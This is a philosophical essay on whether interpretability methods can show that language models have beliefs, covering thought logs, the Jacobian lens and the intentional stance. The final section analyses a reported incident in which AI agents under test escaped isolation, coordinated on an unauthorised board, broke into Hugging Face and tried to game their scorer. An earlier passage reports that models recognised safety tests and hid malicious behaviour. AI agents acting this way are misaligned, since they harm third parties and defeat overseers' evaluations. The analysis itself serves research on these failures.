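Even if every entry in a thought log were clearly a belief or a goal, other logs might also fit the system. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, applies an old argument by Quine and Donald Davidson to thought logging. The argument is that if a system's attitudes are whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour and organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. Chalmers's chess log illustrates this.

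| Entry | Original log | Rival log |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game | Lose the game |
| Judgement, with probability 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win | Moving the queen to f8 will lose |
| Action | Move the queen to f8 | Move the queen to f8 |

If we swap winning and losing throughout the log, the resulting rival log explains every later move equally well. We can exclude it by requiring most of the system's beliefs to be true, as Davidson did. If the move usually wins, then according to the rival log, a very successful player has a long series of false beliefs. Requiring mostly true beliefs is reasonable, but the requirement comes from the interpreter rather than the moves.

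Other rival interpretations are harder to exclude. A system trained by rewarding wins might have the goal of winning, or the goal of reaching positions like those that training rewarded. The two goals coincide in ordinary games, and most of the system's beliefs are true under either log. The conference abstract concludes that we must either find strict constraints that fix a single interpretation or give up the view that attitudes depend on the best interpretation.

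Chalmers isn't committed to that view, because he allows the log to draw on internal states, the environment and the system's history. He also points to theories on which a state's content depends on the information it carries and how the system uses it. If an internal state varies with whether a move actually wins, that favours the original log over the reversed one. But theories of content can disagree about the same state, so the interpreter still has to choose a theory, and also has to decide which attitudes are important enough to record. A useful thought log would therefore have to include its assumptions, and the entries that stay the same under several reasonable sets of assumptions would deserve the most trust.

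### Words a model is ready to say

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a running log in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a tiny change in the activations affects the network's final activations at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

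J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

Combining J with the weights that turn final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations along a token's direction tends to make the model more likely to say that token, now or later. Researchers can list the tokens whose directions are strongest at any point in the text.

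For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against the idea that the "spider" direction simply contained an "8".

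The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers to different questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Number swaps succeeded least often, either because the model handles numbers in some other way or because the directions for number words don't match its own representation of numbers.

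Some uses of the same information did not depend on these directions. After a swap, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This complicates the condition of use, because a state can guide a model's answers about something without guiding everything the model does with the same information.

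These results concern only concepts, a limit Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, or whether the model has an attitude, such as belief, towards them. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" came to the top of the list, although the model presumably had no view about oranges. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that had been hidden. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as the model's recognition that it was being tested. That is plausible, but a model that was only considering whether the scenario was fake could produce the same words, and removing them might still affect what it did.

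Their broader interpretation draws on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. They argue that the directions they found do a similar job in language models, though without the feedback loops that the theory describes in brains. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). The two exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers while the researchers were still revising the report, partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions, so their commentary is not a fully independent check on it.

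Even if the comparison with a workspace is right, it doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs. A person can reason with and talk about a supposition, a plan or an imagined orange, none of which is a belief, so something can be available for reasoning and report without being a belief.

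## What to conclude when the chain cannot be established

The chain from weights to meaning stops before its last link for the "Texas" features, and much earlier for most states in large models. What we can conclude depends on why it stops.

### Three kinds of failure

Usually, the chain is incomplete because nobody has found the next link yet. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the scrambled request for malicious software, something in its computation caused the refusal, but nobody could trace it through the error nodes. In such a case, we can claim what the earlier links support and suspend judgement about the rest.

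A failed search is strong evidence against a state only if the search would probably have found the state had it existed. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain state, and our method never reports a state that isn't there. If the method finds 60% of the states that exist, a failed search lowers the probability to about 29%. If it finds only 10% of them, the probability falls to about 47%, so we have learned almost nothing. The linear probes for black and white discs failed on the Othello network even though it kept track of the discs, because the probes used the wrong categories.

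A second kind of failure occurs when several incompatible mappings pass every test, as thousands did for seven neurons. We can then claim only what the mappings have in common, but that may be enough for some purposes. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a method splits activations into one component for speech and one for music, but an equally good solution mixes speech and music in both components. Either solution can be used to detect whether there is any sound, but only the first allows someone to remove the music by switching off one component. Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying each component separately, while steering a model may only require finding the right group of components.

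In her discussion of tacit knowledge, Budding describes a third possibility, that a structure might guide behaviour without having any semantic description, even in principle. She regards it as an empirical question whether anyone can identify such structures. By contrast, if researchers with the right tools can locate and describe a network's rule for matching verbs to subjects, that rule is tacit only in the sense that finding it takes work.

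| Failure | What we may still claim | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found the link | Whatever the earlier links support | A better search |
| Several mappings pass every test | What the mappings have in common | A test on which they differ |
| No semantic description exists | The structure's causes and effects | A different theory of content |

It is hard to show that a failure is of the third kind rather than the first, because in both cases researchers look for a description and don't find one. To tell them apart, researchers need an argument from a theory of content, and theories can disagree even about simple cases. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on every input, and later weights use it to make certain words less probable. By Harding's information condition, the neuron represents nothing, because an activation that never varies can't reduce anyone's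 uncertainty. Someone with another theory might say that it represents a standing assumption that those words are rare.

### Dropping the claim

When the chain cannot be established, an eliminativist gives up the claim about meaning. This is reasonable for a particular state if we have good evidence that it has no semantic description, but premature if nobody has found one yet. Even Ramsey and colleagues made their eliminativism conditional on how human memory turns out to work.

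Another common reason for rejecting all talk of beliefs in language models is that the models "just" predict the next word. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) describes this as the argument that a complete account of the algorithm makes psychological descriptions redundant. He replies with Marr's levels of analysis. Human skin detects whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and nerves carry the signals to the brain. These descriptions are compatible with each other and with the statement that someone feels cold. If a lower-level description ruled out a psychological one, a complete neuroscience would show that nobody feels cold.

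This is a good reply to the word "just", but it doesn't refute eliminativists who think talk of beliefs is false for other reasons, such as the argument from shared weights.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita wants to replace psychological vocabulary with neutral terms. A "K-state", which replaces knowledge, connects a query to a base of information and then to an output. A "B-state" adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and a "D-state" ranks possible outputs relative to a goal. These terms avoid suggesting that a model believes or wants things as people do, but they don't settle what its states are about. We would still have to explain why an item in the base of information is about Texas and not about text about Texas.

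### Beliefs as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a method of prediction called the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Interpretivists go further and hold that having beliefs consists in being interpretable in this way. On their view, a gap in the chain from weights to meaning doesn't matter, because having beliefs doesn't depend on that chain.

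DeVita objects that interpretivism ascribes mental states too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to find dust, but he thinks this doesn't describe what is really happening. Chalmers offers a compromise, quasi-interpretivism, in which a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret it as believing something, whether or not it has a real belief. DeVita finds this unsatisfying because a model might have rich internal states that are unlike human ones, and a description based on behaviour could miss them.

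Jerry Fodor argued that we can predict people from their beliefs and desires because people really have such states. The same method often predicts language models' answers, but that doesn't show that they have beliefs too. Shevlin points out that models train on a vast amount of text by people who have beliefs and talk about them, so we would expect models to answer like believers whether or not they have beliefs. Some of their mistakes also suggest that they are repeating the kinds of things people say about themselves. When Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a vending machine, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie.

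Some researchers therefore treat a model's beliefs like those of a character in a play. Shevlin also sees a difficulty with this. We can predict a character's behaviour partly because the author or actor has a mind. One could answer that a model's text is like the Surrealists' game in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits early models, whose tone and personality changed constantly, better than current assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web and use tools.

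Engineers can still use the intentional stance when it works. But they can't use it to choose between sets of beliefs and goals that predict equally well, as with the chess log in which winning and losing were swapped. They also can't use it to determine when its predictions will stop working.

### Explanations that do not depend on lower levels

In 1974, Fodor defended the independence of the "special sciences", such as economics and psychology. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People have used shells, coins, banknotes and cheques as money, and these have no interesting physical property in common. The law could therefore be true and useful even though no law of physics corresponds to it. By the same reasoning, "the model believes that Dallas is in Texas" could be a good explanation even if the states that make it true differ from one model to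 another and nobody can derive the explanation from the weights.

Shevlin accepts this more readily for some mental concepts than for others. He calls a concept "deep" if it requires a particular mechanism. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, but they can still tell whether two pictured objects are the same shape after a rotation. We say that they solve the task without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, so the concept of imagery seems to include how the task is done. He calls belief and desire "shallow" because they depend little on mechanism. If he is right, the missing links in a network would count more against its having mental images than against its having beliefs.

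Fodor's argument shows only that a higher-level explanation can be good without being derived from a lower-level one. Economists still had to support Gresham's law with evidence about money, and anyone who says that a model has a belief also needs evidence suited to that claim.

His argument also protects only claims about the whole system, such as "The model believes that Dallas is in Texas," which could be true however the system works. "This activation pattern represents Texas" is a claim about a part, so evidence about that part can refute it. Interpretivism has the same limit. Someone who adopts either view because the chain is broken can keep the first claim but has no new reason to accept the second.

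### A machine that looks up its answers

If evidence about the whole system has to come from its behaviour, we need to know how much behaviour can establish. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to show that behaviour can't establish intelligence. A conversation of limited length can go only so many sensible ways, and Block imagined a computer whose programmers have stored a suitable reply for every one of them. It could talk sensibly about any topic, but only by looking up each reply.

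Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, uses the example to criticize a well-known 2023 study by Microsoft researchers, who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that a version of Block's machine could also pass such tests. He thinks intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers, so researchers have to look inside it.

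GPT-4 solved new problems for which nobody could have stored the answers. Grzankowski accepts that such models are more flexible than Block's machine, but he thinks they might still lack sensitivity to meaning. In an example he takes from Dretske, a soprano sings a word that means "love", and the pitch of the note shatters a glass. The meaning of the word makes no difference. In an intelligent system, by contrast, a state should have its effects because of what it means. Dretske explains this by a history of selection, as teleosemantic theories do. Grzankowski thinks training could give a network such a history, and that interpretability research can help show whether its states have their effects because of what they mean.

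Block's example proves that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but behaviour may still be good evidence of intelligence in machines that someone could build. If a person had 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, Block's machine would need 10³⁰ stored replies for its tenth turn alone. Any real system that converses this well must use some shorter method, as the network that adds modulo 113 does for sums.

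But a real system can use a lookup table for part of its behaviour, such as a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin", and testers can ask only a limited number of questions. Block's argument therefore applies best to short tests and familiar questions.

### We ascribe beliefs to people without looking inside

Nobody has traced a chain from anyone's brain cells to the belief that it is raining, yet we are sure people have such beliefs. Requiring such a chain for neural networks may therefore seem unfair.

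Grzankowski answers that we rely on background knowledge when we judge people and animals by their behaviour. If a child passes a test of understanding that others can have false beliefs, we assume that much the same is happening in her brain as in an adult's. Evolutionary biology and brain studies support this assumption, and to some extent they support it for a crow that bends a straw into a tool. A language model is made of different materials and was trained on a large part of the internet, so we can't assume that the same process lies behind the same answer. Grzankowski thinks we would need tests designed for unfamiliar kinds of intelligence, and he doesn't conclude that models lack it.

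This reply is incomplete, because people ascribed beliefs to each other long before anyone knew about evolution or brains. But they could see that others had bodies like their own, grew up in similar ways and responded to the same things. That is weaker support than neuroscience provides, but a language model lacks most of it too.

Another reply is that ascribing beliefs to people does more than predict what they will do. According to the theory of mindshaping, which Friedman and Duede discuss, it also holds them to certain standards. If we say a colleague believes the meeting is at noon, we expect her to turn up then or explain why she didn't, and she is more predictable because she knows we expect this. Ascribing beliefs to a model could work the same way only if the model learned to hold itself to such standards. Its behaviour could show whether it has.

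The comparison with people shows that we can ascribe beliefs without a complete chain. We have less background knowledge about language models, though, so the conclusion has to rest more on their behaviour.

### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think researchers should begin with behaviour anyway. They propose "ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis", which means observing what a system does while systematically varying its surroundings. For a language model, the surroundings are mainly a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on.

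They borrow the idea from a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that neuroscientists had come to neglect behaviour. For example, certain fish use a weak electric field to find their way in the dark. Researchers had learned a lot about how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they found that these signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover only a small area. They then tested signals of this second kind in the laboratory and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

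Friedman and Duede give a similar example with language models. Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue or read about it before answering and choosing again. Their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices shifted with them. This result matters to anyone who relies on a model during a long conversation, and describing it doesn't require deciding whether the models have beliefs.

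Behaviour can also expose a false explanation. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators varied who was present, whether the horse wore blinders and whether the questioner knew the answer. They found, without examining his brain, that Hans was responding to unintended cues, since he was right only when the questioner knew the answer. Grzankowski himself tells this story, and it is a good example of what Friedman and Duede recommend.

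Friedman and Duede also warn that internal evidence is easy to misread on its own. In one study they discuss, a model seemed to have chosen "hat" as the last word of a rhyming couplet, but the alternative "cat" still influenced how it wrote the line. The study treated this as evidence against a real intention, since intentions are supposed to involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a second option open.

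Friedman and Duede admit that results from one setting may not hold in another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. But people use models in settings that nobody has tested, and they need some reason to expect the same behaviour there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that we know only through its behaviour to an oracle, whose predictions we can trust only because of its record. If we knew that one mechanism produced all of a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower, we would have a better reason to expect the right answer when a question is worded differently. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect a test. They don't want to abandon work on mechanisms, and they are right that behaviour should guide it. It seems less clear that behaviour should matter more than mechanisms when the worry is about situations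 that nobody can test in advance.

### Expecting the gap to close

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope researchers will eventually find the missing links. They distinguish the concepts a machine uses from those humans understand. Some of the machine's concepts may be new to us, but we could learn them with effort or a good explanation. Others may be "alien concepts", which we could never understand. According to the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, humans can understand everything important for the machine's behaviour if its knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. In the weak version, humans can understand most of what is important under the same condition.

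Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. They leave the complexity class undefined, so nobody can test the principle yet. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the weak version is true, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

They motivate the principle by comparing it to a result in the theory of computation. A universal computer can simulate any other computer, so perhaps a mind of the right kind can understand any other mind of that kind. But simulating is much easier than understanding. With enough time and paper, a person could do every multiplication in the network that adds modulo 113 without ever noticing the circles.

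There is some evidence that people can learn from a machine's concepts. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which chess grandmasters improved with the help of concepts that researchers had extracted from a program. But the researchers could only teach concepts that people are able to learn, so their success is little evidence of how many alien concepts remain.

Even if the principle is true, it mainly helps when nobody has found a link yet. Better understanding might still leave several possible mappings. A structure that people understand completely, such as the circles in the addition network, may still have no meaning, or none that we can determine.

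### Judging methods by their usefulness

Some researchers no longer make understanding the immediate goal. Joshi and colleagues summarise the case that Neel Nanda and colleagues made in 2025 for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal and judge their methods by how well they perform on it. A sparse autoencoder that rebuilds activations accurately and has plausible labels for its features may still not be useful. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders after negative results on practical tasks.

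Interpretivists also value usefulness, but they make a claim about what it is to have a belief. A pragmatic researcher can leave that question open and ask only whether a method detects more lies than other methods.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a substitute task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Suppose engineers want to detect when a model deceives its users, and they test a probe on conversations in which they have told the model to play a liar. The probe could be tracking deception or role-play. Either would produce a high score on the test, but only a probe that tracks deception would help with a model that deceives people without being told to. The engineers therefore have to rule out role-play as the explanation, which raises again the questions about internal states that they hoped to avoid. Joshi and colleagues cite a real case in which probes built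 on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed.

A pragmatic researcher could answer by testing the probe on more varied conversations, including some in which the model deceives without being told to. That is sensible where examples are available, but it can't help much with rare and dangerous behaviour, for which there may be no examples until it is too late.

Joshi and colleagues also checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. This was only a pilot study, and such wording may be partly convention. Still, the finding is also an argument for the pragmatic side, since a researcher who reports only how well a method worked on a task is less tempted to claim that a state represents something.

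### The motives of the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

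The investigators reconstructed this motive from what the agents did and wrote. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) explains, in a post with the same title as the report, that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. This order of events supports METR's conclusion, because agents who could already cheat had more use for information about the scorer than for the answers.

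The written evidence needs some caution because, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and even a genuine transcript may not give the real reasons for an action. The actions are a useful check on the text, and here they seem to agree with it.

"The agents wanted to understand the scorer" is a good explanation by the standards of the intentional stance, but it leaves open why they wanted to. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task, and that influencing the evaluator had become a useful way to do it. They might instead have wanted a high score for its own sake, or many might have gone along with what others wrote on the board. Researchers could follow Friedman and Duede's advice and repeat the test in a secure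 simulation, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the results one might expect.

| Change | If the goal is to complete the task | If the goal is a high score | If the agents follow each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks the work instead of the scorer | They do the work | They try to mislead the person | They do what the others do |
| There is no message board | Little change | Little change | Most lose interest in the scorer |

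But the agents might recognise the simulation as a test and behave better than they otherwise would. A mechanistic account could help. Researchers would look for an internal state that is active when an agent considers how the scorer will judge it, and change that state to see whether the agent chooses differently. If they found the state in the original runs, they would depend less on simulations and on what the agents wrote.

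A mechanistic account could also help to explain where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such investigations should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the cause. Researchers might see when the mechanism formed, as Nanda and colleagues did with the addition network, by examining copies of the model saved before and after each run. They could then test whether a countermeasure had removed the mechanism or only made the agents hide its effects.

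Current methods would probably not have provided all this. Even for a single agent, Aghzal and colleagues had trouble creating the matched runs that activation patching needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explanations of a model may not explain a group of agents, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock. The scorer and the message board were outside the model, so even a complete account of its weights would have explained only part of what happened.
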